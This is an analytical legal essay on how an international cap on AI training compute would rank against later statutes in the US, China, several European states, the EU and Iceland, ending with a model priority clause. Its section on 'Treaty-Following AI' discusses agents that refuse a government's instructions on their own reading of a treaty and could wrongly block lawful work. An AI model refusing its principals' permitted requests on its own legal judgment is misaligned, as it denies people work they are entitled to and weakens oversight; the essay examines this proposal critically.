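Senate treaties are now the exception. In *Treaties' End*, Oona Hathaway (2008) counted 375 of them and 2,744 executive agreements of all kinds between 1980 and 2000, so about one agreement in eight was a Senate treaty. Over a quarter of the Senate treaties dealt with extradition and criminal assistance, and only 15 with arms control.

A compute cap would look a lot like arms control, where US presidents usually seek the Senate's consent. President Obama did so for New START, the 2010 agreement with Russia, which was to cut both countries' strategic nuclear stockpiles by 30 per cent, according to Yoo's *Rational Treaties*. But Congress has also approved an arms control agreement by joint resolution of both houses. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow on the same day. The treaty limiting missile defences went to the Senate alone,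 while both houses approved the five-year freeze on missile launchers.

Sending an agreement through both houses makes Senate approval only somewhat easier. Most bills can be filibustered, so 41 senators can still block an agreement by refusing to end debate, compared with the 34 needed to block a treaty. Both houses can agree in advance on a procedure that rules out a filibuster, as they have for trade agreements.

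The larger advantage of a congressional-executive agreement is that it needs fewer votes, because one act can both approve the agreement and implement it. A cap would need licences, inspectors, a budget and penalties, all of which require a statute, so a President who chose the Senate route would have to win two thirds of the Senate and then majorities in both houses. Those votes can be far apart. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998.

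Some lawyers think this shortcut is unconstitutional. Williams's *Text and Structure in Historical Context* describes the argument that Laurence Tribe of Harvard made against the trade agreements of the 1990s. Tribe argued that because the Constitution created a distinct treaty power and attached a two-thirds vote to it, interpreters should presume that the vote is required whenever the government uses that power, even if another procedure is more convenient and presidents have long used it. In 2001 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether the North American trade agreement required such a vote, calling this a political question.

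Williams rejects Tribe's conclusion on historical grounds. The framers set treaties apart because they believed that natural law stood above every government and made treaties binding. Lawyers have since abandoned that theory, and Williams thinks the case for an exclusive treaty power fails without it. Courts seem unlikely to undo decades of trade agreements, but the objection still has political force. In July 2021, 24 senators co-sponsored a bill to require a two-thirds vote on any new nuclear agreement with Iran. Senators who disliked an AI agreement could make the same demand.

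### The last-in-time rule

A treaty approved by the Senate and a congressional-executive agreement both rank below the Constitution and have the same rank as federal statutes. When two rules of equal rank conflict, American courts apply the later one.

The US Supreme Court explained why in the *Head Money Cases* (1884). Congress had imposed a tax of 50 cents on every foreign passenger who arrived by ship. Agents for a Dutch steamship sued to recover the tax they had paid, arguing among other things that it breached American treaties. The court held that Congress may modify or repeal a treaty as it may any other law. The President and the Senate make treaties, while making a statute also involves the House of Representatives, and the court saw no reason why adding the House should give a statute less force.

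In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of sugar from the Dominican Republic sought the duty-free entry that Hawaiian sugar received under a separate agreement. They relied on a treaty promising that Dominican goods would face no higher duties than those of other countries. The court doubted that the treaty covered special agreements like Hawaii's, but said the importers would lose even if it did, because Congress had passed the tariff law after the treaty was made. It said that foreign governments dissatisfied with such a law could complain to the President.

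Suppose the United States joins an agreement in 2028 that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and in 2031 Congress authorises a national laboratory to exceed the cap. An American court would apply the 2031 act and allow the run, even though the run would breach the agreement.

A later treaty also displaces an earlier statute that conflicts with it, but *Whitney* limits this effect to self-executing provisions. A new self-executing cap would therefore override older laws that permitted larger runs.

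Sole executive agreements rank lower. According to Hathaway, a federal statute overrides such an agreement regardless of which came first, unless the agreement was meant to carry out a treaty obligation, in which case the last-in-time rule applies. An existing statute that protects trade secrets would therefore override a hotline agreement that required the government to share a company's test results.

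### State laws on AI

Much of the American law on frontier AI, including California's Senate Bill 53, is state law. Under Article VI of the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes both prevail over state law, even if the state law came later.

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) took this further. Congress passed a law in 1913 to protect migratory birds, but two federal judges held that the Constitution left the subject to the states. The government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect birds that fly between the two countries, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing that law. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws needed to carry it out, even if it could not have passed them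 without a treaty.

Congress could probably regulate most frontier training without this help, because it has the power to regulate commerce between the states and the companies sell their models nationwide. The case would matter more for a university that trained a model on its own chips and never sold it.

The Supreme Court has since become more cautious. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a Pennsylvania woman under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention for smearing chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The court read the statute as not covering such a local crime, and did not overrule *Missouri v. Holland*. If Congress wants a statute on AI training to apply to small laboratories and private individuals, it should therefore write that plainly into the text.

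A treaty displaces only those state laws that conflict with it. Senate Bill 53 places safety duties on developers of large models, and a developer can obey both those duties and a training cap. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is more likely to conflict with a cap, because it bars state authorities from restricting the private use of computing resources unless they have a compelling reason and the restriction is narrow. A federal statute enforcing the cap would prevail over the Montana act. If the treaty were not self-executing and Congress had passed no statute to implement it, a court would have no rule to apply against Montana. Texas could keep its procedural rules in *Medellín* for the same reason.

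### Hathaway's case for the route through both houses

Hathaway argues that Congress should approve nearly every international agreement by majorities in both houses. She thinks a two-thirds vote in the Senate produces a weaker promise, because of how American law treats each kind of agreement once it is in force.

Part of her argument is about enforcement. A congressional-executive agreement rests on a statute, so American courts generally presume that it operates as domestic law. A Senate treaty may not be self-executing, and *Medellín*, which the Supreme Court decided in the year she published, made that harder to predict. A congressional-executive agreement also already has the consent of the House, which must approve the funding.

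Hathaway also argues that a President who takes the country out of a congressional-executive agreement cannot repeal the statute beneath it. If that statute criminalized training above 10^24 FLOP, such training would remain a crime until Congress changed the law. But when a President leaves a self-executing Senate treaty, the treaty's rules also lose their domestic force. Hathaway admits that the law on leaving either kind of agreement is unsettled. She counts only agreements that Congress approves after negotiation as a full substitute for Senate treaties.

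Her data show that the United States uses both routes for investment, maritime matters and nuclear safety without any consistent legal reason, and that its Senate procedure is rare abroad. Only five other countries required a legislative supermajority for treaties in general: Algeria, Burundi, Iraq, Micronesia and the Philippines. But she did not measure how often the United States kept the agreements it made by each route, so her argument about reliability rests on legal reasoning.

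Julian Nyarko tested the question with data in 2019, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, and reached the opposite conclusion. He compared how long agreements stayed in force using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. His own summary of the study, published by Cambridge University Press under the same title, puts the sample at 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012. Senate treaties lasted longer. He attributes the difference to the political difficulty of winning the Senate's consent, which a President will accept only for a promise that he takes seriously. If he is right, other governments can learn something about American intentions when a President chooses the harder route.

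Barbara Koremenos (2019) objected to Nyarko's measure of durability. He treated an agreement as having ended when it dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list, and counted agreements that lasted longer as more durable. But governments intend some agreements to be short. Hathaway's data include 220 executive agreements on debt, and an agreement to reschedule a loan has served its purpose once the borrower repays. Nyarko controlled for several factors, including which president was in office, but these controls may not capture how long the parties meant each agreement to last.

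A demanding procedure also has limits as a signal. *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) points out that such a procedure may show that the current leader intends to comply, but not whether her successors will. This matters for an AI agreement because it would have to remain in force under several successive leaders.

Hathaway has the better argument about what a court can enforce, but much of her argument's advantage doesn't apply to a training cap, which would need a detailed statute on either route. That statute would survive a President's decision to leave, whether it accompanied a Senate treaty or approved a congressional-executive agreement. The route through both houses still has the advantage of leaving no gap between ratification and implementation. Nyarko's finding is nevertheless a reason to seek a large majority. A President with 67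 votes in the Senate could avoid this gap by submitting a treaty and refusing to ratify it until Congress had passed the implementing statute, which is already common American practice.

### China

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify a treaty, and the President then ratifies it in accordance with that decision. The Standing Committee has about 170 members, meets roughly every two months and passes most statutes. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, it must approve political treaties, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese statutes, and treaties that the parties have agreed must be ratified. A binding cap on training would almost certainly fall into one of these categories. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements, perhaps including one on an incident channel.

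A regulation from China's State Council, in force since January 2023, sets out in more detail how ministries negotiate treaties and submit them for approval. Legislators have also planned for some years to revise the 1990 law, so negotiators should check its current text.

China's constitution does not specify the rank of a treaty. Many Chinese scholars infer that a treaty ratified by the Standing Committee ranks with the statutes the same body passes, and that one approved by the State Council ranks with its regulations. On that view, a later statute could override a training cap in China, as it could in the United States.

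The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 did not settle the matter. Article 30 requires treaties to comply with the constitution and commits the state to perform them in good faith. Article 31 requires the state to take appropriate measures to apply them, but only in ways that do not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. An official seeking to exempt a military laboratory from an AI agreement could cite that condition. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, other governments would not have to accept it as an excuse.

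Some Chinese statutes contain a priority clause, which requires courts to apply a treaty instead of the statute where the two differ. The Civil Procedure Law has one, with an exception for provisions on which China has made a reservation, and maritime law has long had one too. Each clause applies only in its own field and can be dropped when the law is replaced. China's general civil law had one from 1987 until 2021, when the new Civil Code replaced that law without including an equivalent. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, later had to instruct judges to rely on the clauses in other statutes.

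An AI treaty would therefore not prevail automatically in a Chinese court. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 is probably the best guide to how China would handle one. The central government reviewed more than 2,300 laws, regulations and departmental rules, and judges then applied the revised Chinese rules rather than the trade agreements. A training cap would probably apply to Chinese companies in the same way, through a statute or regulation with its own licences and penalties. Chinese courts cannot strike down statutes, so the cap would depend on continued support from the Standing Committee and the government.

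### The United Kingdom, Germany, France and the Netherlands

The British government ratifies treaties, and Parliament can only object. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the government may not ratify, but it can give its reasons for ratifying and try again, and the Commons can object each time. The House of Lords can only delay ratification. Cope and colleagues call the United Kingdom a borderline case of parliamentary approval, because the government needs no vote in favour.

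In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that British judges cannot enforce a ratified treaty without a statute. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that supported the price of tin, had run out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, including the United Kingdom, and lost. Once Parliament passes an implementing statute, the treaty rule ranks as an ordinary Act, and a later Parliament can repeal it.

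In Germany, Article 59 of the constitution requires a federal statute for any treaty that regulates the country's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation. The Bundestag, the lower house, passes the statute, and for some subjects the Bundesrat, which represents the states, must also agree. The treaty has the same rank as that statute, so a later statute can override it. Another article ranks the general rules of international law above statutes, but these are customary rules, and none of them limits AI training.

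France gives treaties a higher rank, above statutes but below the constitution. Parliament must authorise ratification of treaties that change matters governed by statute or commit public money, and a training cap would do both. Under Article 55 of the constitution, a treaty that France has ratified and published then prevails over statutes, including later ones, provided the other party also applies it. If the United States openly ignored a two-party AI agreement with France, a French developer could argue that the cap no longer prevailed over French statutes. The condition is harder to apply to an agreement among many states, where one party may cheat while thirty comply.

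The Netherlands matters because ASML, which is based there, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Both houses of the Dutch parliament must approve a treaty, which they can do tacitly by letting 30 days pass without asking for a debate. A treaty that departs from the constitution needs two thirds of the votes in each house.

Article 94 of the Dutch constitution requires courts to disapply national law, including the constitution, that conflicts with treaty provisions "binding on all persons". A treaty rule that "no person may train" a model above a certain size could therefore prevail over an earlier or later Dutch statute, but a duty on states to "adopt or maintain measures" would not.

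### Agreements made by the EU

France, Germany and the Netherlands might never ratify an AI treaty separately, because the EU can make one itself. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, decides whether to do so, usually by qualified majority and with the European Parliament's consent.

Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes agreements concluded by the EU binding on its institutions and member states. The European Court of Justice ranks these agreements below the EU's founding treaties but above its regulations and directives. Through EU law, they also prevail over national statutes. Germany therefore could not escape an EU agreement by passing a later statute, even though German law ordinarily allows a later statute to override a treaty.

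The Council of Europe's convention on AI would therefore rank above the AI Act once in force. It would also bind France on matters within the EU's powers, although France has not signed it separately. If the EU later weakened the AI Act's testing rules, the convention would still require the EU to have measures for assessing and mitigating risks.

The convention's higher rank may have little practical effect. For an individual to get part of the AI Act annulled, the convention would have to pass the *Intertanko* test, and its broad instructions to governments probably fail it. Judges could still read an unclear provision of the Act in line with the convention. The European Commission can also sue a member state for failing to carry out an EU agreement, whether or not the agreement gives individuals rights. In 2004 it won such a case against France over pollution in the Étang de Berre lagoon,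 under the same Mediterranean rules that the local fishermen had relied on.

A cap on training would be harder for the EU to accept alone. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, and a cap that covered military laboratories would affect it. Both the EU and its members would then probably have to join the agreement, and every member would have to ratify it. This can be slow. The Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada in October 2016, and several national parliaments had still not approved that agreement many years later.

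The table gives the default position in each system, before any special protection that a legislature might add.

| Route | Who must consent | Is a further statute needed for a training cap? | Default rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Senate treaty | President and two thirds of senators present | Yes, for penalties and money | Equal to federal statutes, above state law |
| US: congressional-executive agreement | President and majorities of both houses | No, if the approving act contains the rules | Equal to federal statutes, above state law |
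| US: sole executive agreement | President | Yes | Normally below federal statutes |
| China | Standing Committee | Almost certainly | Not specified; probably equal to a statute |
| United Kingdom | Government, unless the Commons objects | Always | None; the implementing Act ranks as a statute |
| Germany | Bundestag, sometimes also the Bundesrat | Yes, for licences and penalties | Federal statute |
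| France | Parliament | Yes, for penalties | Above statutes, below the constitution |
| Netherlands | Both houses, sometimes tacitly | Yes, for penalties | Above all national law, if binding on all persons |
| EU agreement | Council, usually with Parliament's consent | Yes, for enforcement | Above EU legislation and national statutes |

### How common each system is

A worldwide AI agreement would have to work in many other legal systems. Hathaway's survey of constitutions in force in 2007 found that 124 countries required the same legislative majority for treaties as for ordinary laws, while 59, including the United States, did not. Fifty constitutions expressly made at least some international law part of national law automatically. Another 26 did not do this but gave treaties some standing in relation to statutes. Their provisions ranged from a duty to interpret statutes in line with human-rights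 treaties to giving treaties priority over statutes.

Verdier and Versteeg (2015), in *International Law in National Legal Systems*, recorded practice as well as constitutional texts, because the texts leave out much of what courts and governments do. They covered 101 countries between 1815 and 2013 and found a long-term trend towards giving treaties direct effect and placing them above statutes. About 30 per cent of the countries were not fully democratic, and how democratic a country was had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether it required its legislature to approve treaties. A parliamentary vote for an AI treaty may therefore be a formality in some countries.

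A treaty's formal rank can also be a poor guide to its practical force where judges depend on the government. Verdier and Versteeg identified 22 countries whose courts were rated as not independent by an international human-rights index in 2011. Sixteen of them distinguished between self-executing treaties and others, a distinction that gives judges an accepted legal reason not to apply an inconvenient treaty.

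Governments rarely change these rules to make their promises more credible. Cope and colleagues extended the survey to 108 countries and found that most had inherited their system from a colonial power or a European model and kept it after independence. Countries that changed their system usually did so after a major political upheaval. Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect to work with the rank each country already gives treaties. In the United States, and probably in China, that is the rank of an ordinary statute.

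## Protecting the agreement against later statutes

A legislature can unintentionally override a treaty that ranks as a statute. For example, it might fund a national laboratory to train a climate model that needs three times the 10^24 FLOP the treaty allows, without anyone mentioning the treaty in the debate.

States have four ways to make treaty rules prevail over later statutes. They can write that priority into the constitution, transfer powers to a common institution, pass a statute that gives the treaty priority, or require later legislators to say so expressly if they want to depart from the treaty. Each of these can guard against accidents like the one with the climate model. A government determined to break the ceiling can overcome any of them, though some would take years.

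### Priority in the constitution

The French and Dutch constitutions rank treaties above statutes, so legislators who want a later statute to prevail over a treaty must first amend the constitution. In France that takes a referendum or three fifths of the votes in a joint session of parliament. In the Netherlands both houses must pass the amendment twice, with an election in between and a two-thirds majority the second time.

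The clause also works only if judges apply it. France has had its clause since 1958, but the Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court, continued to apply later statutes that conflicted with treaties until *Nicolo* in 1989. It had thought that setting aside an act of parliament was not an administrative judge's role. Disputes over a licence to train a model would normally go to the administrative courts, so before 1989 the French clause would have given a compute ceiling little protection against later statutes.

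A country can also add a clause to its constitution for a single agreement. Irish voters approved an amendment in 1972, before Ireland joined the European Communities, that shielded laws "necessitated by the obligations of membership" from constitutional challenge. A similar amendment could protect an AI treaty in a country whose constitution gives treaties a low rank.

A treaty's constitutional priority over later statutes normally lasts only as long as the treaty binds the state. A government that can withdraw on its own can therefore remove the protection without amending the constitution or any statute.

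### A transfer of powers: *Costa v ENEL*

In March 1964 the Italian Constitutional Court applied the last-in-time rule to the law that had nationalised the power industry, and let it prevail over the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. Four months later, Flaminio Costa's electricity bill brought the same law before the European Court of Justice (1964), which reached the opposite result. The official summary of its judgment sets out the argument in these steps:

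1. Unlike an ordinary treaty, the EEC Treaty created its own legal system. This became part of each member's law when the treaty took effect, and national courts must apply it.
2. The members gave the Community institutions, legal personality and real powers, for an unlimited time. They limited their own sovereign rights in order to do so.
3. They thereby created law that binds their citizens as well as themselves.
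4. Each member accepted this law on the basis of reciprocity, so none can put its own later measure above it.
5. If national law could override Community law, it would no longer be Community law, and the legal basis of the Community would itself be in doubt.

The judges concluded that the transfer of powers brought "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights". They also noted that several of the treaty's articles let members ask for permission to depart from a rule, which would have been pointless if members could do so by passing a law.

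Reciprocity is not enough to support this argument, because states accept most treaties on that basis and many national courts still apply later statutes that conflict with them. The argument depends on the first two steps, which would be hard for an AI treaty to satisfy. The MIRI draft does transfer power to the Coalition Technical Body by letting it change thresholds. But the Executive Council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China would each have a veto, as in an ordinary treaty organisation.

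An AI treaty would also need a court of its own. According to Hofmann, an EU lawyer at the University of Luxembourg, the central innovation of *Costa* was that the common legal order itself determines when it takes precedence over national law. This was possible because a minor judge in Milan could refer a question to a common court and was bound by the answer. The United States and China seem very unlikely to give a foreign court that role over their AI laboratories.

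Primacy also depends on national courts accepting the common court's claim to it. The Italian Constitutional Court did not allow ordinary judges to set aside conflicting statutes themselves until 1984, and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected parts of the primacy doctrine in 2021. Mańko (2024), writing for the European Parliament's research service, places primacy in the EU's "most fundamental constitutional core", but no article of the EU's founding treaties states it. The "permanent" limitation also ends when a member leaves, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

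### Priority clauses in statutes

The United Kingdom has no constitution that ranks above statutes, so its Parliament used a statute to give Community law priority. Under section 2(4) of the European Communities Act 1972, any enactment "passed or to be passed" had effect subject to Community law. The words "to be passed" referred to later statutes, and in the *Factortame* litigation British judges disapplied one. Parliament ended this arrangement by repealing the 1972 Act when the country left the EU, but preserved the Act's main effects until the end of 2020.

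By then Parliament had already enacted a successor, section 7A of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, which it inserted in 2020. Section 7A gives domestic force to the agreement under which the United Kingdom left the EU, and makes "every enactment" subject to it. Parliament had to pass such a clause because Article 4 of the agreement requires the United Kingdom to legislate so that its courts can disapply conflicting national law. An AI treaty could contain the same requirement. A state that repealed its priority clause would then be in breach at once, which would warn the other parties before any developer had exceeded the ceiling.

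The British government soon showed how to get round section 7A, by asking Parliament for power to act regardless of the agreement. In September 2020 it introduced a bill that would have let ministers make rules on trade with Northern Ireland that broke the agreement. A minister told the House of Commons that this would break international law "in a very specific and limited way". The government came under heavy political pressure over the bill, and it dropped those parts in December, after it had settled the dispute with the EU.

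Norway and Iceland accept much of EU law without belonging to the EU, through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA). Protocol 35 to the agreement obliges them to introduce, "if necessary", a statutory provision under which EEA rules they have put into national law prevail over other statutes. The agreement does not require them to transfer legislative powers.

Under section 2 of Norway's EEA Act, statutory provisions that serve to fulfil Norway's obligations under the agreement prevail over other provisions on the same matter. Kári (2023), *Bókun 35 við EES-samninginn*, reproduces the section in Icelandic. The clause gives priority to the Norwegian provisions that carry out EEA rules, so it does not protect an EEA rule that parliament has not properly enacted.

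Veronika Finanger faced this problem after a car crash in which her driver was drunk. Norwegian law denied compensation to passengers who knew their driver was drunk, while European directives on motor insurance required it. In 2000 the Norwegian Supreme Court applied the Norwegian law because parliament had not adequately put the directives into national law. Five years later the court held the state liable for her loss. Carl Baudenbacher (2026), in *Protocol 35*, cites a worse failure, in which Norway's welfare administration enforced unlawful residence requirements for decades despite the clause. A legislature that wants to protect a compute ceiling should therefore copy the ceiling and its counting rules exactly into the statute.

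### Iceland's dispute over Protocol 35

Iceland passed only a rule of conforming interpretation. Article 3 of its EEA Act of 1993 requires judges to read statutes in line with the EEA Agreement "in so far as appropriate". According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Letter of formal notice to Iceland concerning Iceland's implementation of Protocol 35* (2017), the Act's preparatory documents went further, stating that a later statute would not displace an EEA rule "unless the legislator specifically states otherwise". The drafters left this assurance out of the Act, and in 2010 the Icelandic Supreme Court held that interpretation could not lead judges to disregard a statute's wording.

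The surveillance authority, which checks that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein keep to the agreement, first raised its doubts in 2012 and received no reply. Anna Bryndís Einarsdóttir's case later showed the harm the missing clause could do. She had worked as a doctor in Denmark before moving back to Iceland in 2019, and had a child a few months later. Iceland's parental leave fund ignored her Danish income and paid her the minimum. According to Vísir's *ESA geti ekki beðið endalaust*, the Supreme Court found in 2024 that the Icelandic statute breached EEA rules but was worded too clearly to be interpreted in line with them. In September 2026 she won about 2.7 million krónur (roughly 20,000 dollars) in damages in a separate lawsuit.

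A week later the authority took Iceland to the EFTA Court, which hears disputes over the agreement in those three countries. *Í mál gegn Íslandi fyrir vanefndir á bókun 35* (Kjartansson, 2026) reports that Iceland's parliament, the Althing, had failed to pass three bills on the subject since 2023, and that the government had just introduced a fourth. The new bill would give priority to clear and unconditional provisions that correctly implement an EEA obligation, unless the Althing has provided otherwise. Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Binnenmarkt-Regel seit 32 Jahren nicht umgesetzt* notes that these provisions would override ordinary statutes but not the constitution.

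Opponents say that the bill hands legislative power to foreigners. Valsson (2026) points out in *Bókun 35* that Iceland's constitution, unlike Norway's, has no clause allowing such a transfer. But law professor Hafsteinn Dan Kristjánsson told Ragnarsson (2026), in *Stjórnarskráin trompi alltaf bókun 35*, that he sees little doubt that the Althing can pass the bill without breaching the constitution. He expects someone to test it in court soon after it passes.

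Baudenbacher, a former president of the EFTA Court, thinks Iceland may not need the clause. Protocol 35 requires one only "if necessary", and he argues that Icelandic courts protect people's rights well enough through interpretation and damages. Einarsdóttir eventually recovered her money, as Finanger did in Norway, which had a priority clause. He concedes that a priority clause might have helped Einarsdóttir in her first case, because Iceland may already have implemented the rule she relied on.

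His argument is plausible for parental benefits, where money can compensate for the loss, but it would be a poor guide for a compute ceiling. If a laboratory relies on a later statute to train a model at 10^25 FLOP, no identifiable person has lost a sum of money that a court could award, so enforcing the ceiling requires a judge who can stop the training run.

By 23 November the Althing had not passed the bill. The Independence Party, which had first proposed it, was now in opposition and against it, according to a hostile column, DV's *Orðið á götunni* (2026). The EFTA Court had not ruled either.

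| Clause | What prevails | Effect on a later statute that conflicts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 2(4), 1972 | Community law | Courts disapply it | Repealed |
| UK, section 7A, 2018 Act | The withdrawal agreement | Courts disapply it | In force |
| Norway, section 2 | Norwegian provisions that implement EEA rules | The EEA-based provision prevails | In force |
| Iceland, Article 3 | Nothing; courts only interpret | It prevails if its wording is clear | In force |
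| Iceland, 2026 bill | Provisions that correctly implement EEA rules | The EEA-based provision prevails, unless the Althing has provided otherwise | Before parliament |

The dispute could affect AI rules directly. The EU's AI Act will bind Norway and Iceland only if the committee that manages the EEA Agreement adds it. The committee had not done so by mid-2025, when the Norwegian government published a draft implementing act, and it is unclear whether the committee has added it since. Once both countries had implemented the Act, Norway's clause would protect the duty to evaluate the largest models from being overridden by a later Norwegian statute. In Iceland, as the law stands, a clearly worded statute could remove that duty.

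### Requiring express words

The exception in the Icelandic bill, "unless the Althing has provided otherwise", leaves parliament free to depart from EEA rules. DV reports that supporters of the bill have argued the Althing would have to do so clearly. According to an earlier DV column, Bjarni Benediktsson, then foreign minister, told the Althing in 2024 that it must always have the last word and could legislate against EEA obligations if it accepted the consequences.

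Canada has had a stricter rule of this kind since 1960. Under the Canadian Bill of Rights, an ordinary statute, the rights it lists override any federal law unless Parliament expressly declares that the law applies despite the Bill. The declaration takes only one sentence, which a government with a majority can add in a crisis. Parliament did this in December 1970 for an emergency act, after Quebec separatists had kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister.

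Courts can also develop such a rule themselves. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the US Coast Guard had seized a British boat carrying liquor 11.5 miles off Massachusetts. A 1924 treaty allowed seizures only within an hour's sailing of the coast, and this boat was too slow to cover 11.5 miles in an hour. After the treaty, Congress had re-enacted a general power to board ships within 12 miles of the coast. The US Supreme Court held that the treaty still applied, because Congress had not clearly expressed a purpose to override it.

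By that reasoning, a general act funding a national laboratory would probably not authorise it to exceed a self-executing compute ceiling, but an act that authorised a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would, even if it never mentioned the treaty.

### Can a parliament bind its successors?

The main objection to statutory priority comes from the doctrine that a parliament cannot bind its successors. In its British form, the doctrine holds that Parliament can make or repeal any law, and that each new Parliament has the same power as the one before. If an old statute could prevail over a new one, the new Parliament would have less power than the old one. Under the doctrine, therefore, a priority clause fails whenever a later statute conflicts with it, even if that statute does not mention the clause.

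English judges accepted this conclusion in *Ellen Street Estates* (1934). A 1919 act set the compensation for land that public authorities took, and provided that inconsistent enactments would have no effect. A 1925 housing act set less generous terms for slum clearance. The Court of Appeal applied the 1925 act, reasoning that Parliament cannot bind itself about the form of later legislation.

*Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002) concerned a greengrocer who had sold bananas by the pound on scales that regulations made under the European Communities Act 1972 no longer allowed. He argued that the Weights and Measures Act 1985, which permitted pounds, had repealed part of the 1972 Act without saying so. Lord Justice Laws rejected the argument because he saw no conflict between the two acts, but he went on to explain what would follow if there were one. He said that courts recognise some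 acts as constitutional statutes, including Magna Carta, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the 1972 Act. In his view, Parliament can repeal these only by express words, or by words so specific that its intention is beyond doubt.

Lord Justice Laws agreed that Parliament cannot bind its successors. He disputed the last step of the objection, that a later Parliament's silence amounts to a decision to override the earlier act. Judges decide how to read that silence under the common law, which they develop through their rulings, and they can read it differently when the earlier statute is important. The later Parliament loses no power, since it can still repeal any statute if it makes its meaning clear.

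Critics can answer that requiring express words still restricts the form of later statutes, which *Ellen Street* ruled out. That is fair if the requirement comes only from an earlier Parliament, but Laws based it on the common law. His view has since gained support, and in *Miller* (2017) the UK Supreme Court accepted that the 1972 Act had a constitutional character. The objection therefore holds against a clause that tries to prevent repeal, but not necessarily against one that requires Parliament to state a repeal expressly.

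A statute on AI training might not qualify as constitutional, however. Lord Justice Laws described a constitutional statute as one that shapes the relationship between citizen and state in a general way, or changes the scope of fundamental rights. A compute ceiling would apply directly to a few dozen companies and laboratories. Parliament should therefore state in the act that later statutes can override it only in express words, and that it regards the act as constitutional, although judges would make the final decision.

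### Why the US Congress cannot give a treaty lasting priority

The US Constitution gives each Congress the same legislative power and the same procedure for using it. An act declaring that an AI treaty prevails over all later acts would itself be a statute, so a later Congress could override it with another statute.

Even a requirement of express words does not bind a later Congress. Under an 1871 statute, repealing a criminal penalty does not spare people who have already committed the crime unless the repealing act expressly says that it does. In 2010 Congress reduced the penalties for crack cocaine without expressly addressing earlier offenders. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court nevertheless applied the lighter penalties to earlier offenders who had not yet been sentenced. Justice Breyer wrote that a later Congress may exempt its act from an earlier one "either expressly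 or by implication as it chooses".

A priority clause in an American statute would still be useful, because it would support the presumption in *Cook* and give judges a reason to look for a reading that avoids conflict. Congress could also adopt a procedural rule that lets any member object to a bill that breaches the ceiling and requires a large majority to overrule the objection. But each house controls its own rules and could change this one. Only a constitutional amendment would give the treaty lasting priority. That normally requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states, far more than the Senate vote needed to join the treaty.

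### Treaty-Following AI

Lawyers have also proposed a technical safeguard. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that states build their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to obey designated treaties. Such an agent would follow its user's instructions unless doing so would breach one of those treaties. The article calls this commitment "self-executing", meaning that the agents would carry it out themselves, but American courts use the term in a different sense.

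A treaty's legal priority over later statutes usually takes effect only after somebody has brought a case. A treaty-following AI agent would act earlier, by refusing a ministry's request to schedule a training run of 10^25 FLOP on a government cluster, even if parliament had just authorised the run and nobody had standing to sue. The proposal is also meant to ease the problem of inspection. Governments dislike letting rivals watch how they use their AI systems, and might prefer to prove that the systems cannot be instructed to break the treaty.

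The proposal has a large gap for a compute ceiling because it covers agents that states deploy but sets aside those of private companies, which do most frontier training. A company could also have human engineers or an ordinary agent set up a training run above the ceiling. The article makes its claims conditional on solving technical problems. An agent that misread the treaty could block lawful work or let a breach through.

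The state that deploys the agents could also disable the safeguard by retraining them, replacing them with another model or giving them a different treaty text, and a later parliament could order it to do so. If the state rents the agents from a company, the company could make the same changes. To prevent this, the other parties would need to check continually which models the state was running, which would bring back some of the inspections that the proposal is meant to reduce. Treaty-following agents would make a breach slower and perhaps easier to notice, but the government that controls them could still decide to breach the treaty.

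### A model priority clause

The following clause is written for an ordinary statute in a country such as the United Kingdom. It protects the first three paragraphs of the redrafted training article, which set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, define how to count operations and identify who is responsible.

> 1. Paragraphs 1 to 3 of the Treaty's article on training ("the training limits") have the force of law.
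> 2. Every other enactment, whether passed before or after this Act, has effect subject to the training limits.
> 3. A later Act may depart from the training limits, or repeal or amend this section, only if it states expressly that it does so notwithstanding the Treaty. A grant of money or a general power to issue licences is not such a statement.
> 4. A court shall disapply any enactment, licence or order so far as it conflicts with the training limits, and may order a person to stop training while it decides.
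> 5. The government shall notify the other Parties within seven days of the introduction of any bill containing a statement under paragraph 3.
> 6. This section ceases to apply when the Treaty ceases to bind the state.

Under paragraph 3, parliament's funding of the climate model does not by itself allow the laboratory to exceed the ceiling. Paragraph 5 gives the other governments time to object while legislators can still change their minds.

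A later parliament could override all these protections by adding "notwithstanding the Treaty" to a bill. Few members would notice the phrase if it were in a long budget act, so the duty in paragraph 5 to notify the other parties also helps legislators at home. If the government failed to notify them, the new act would probably still be valid.

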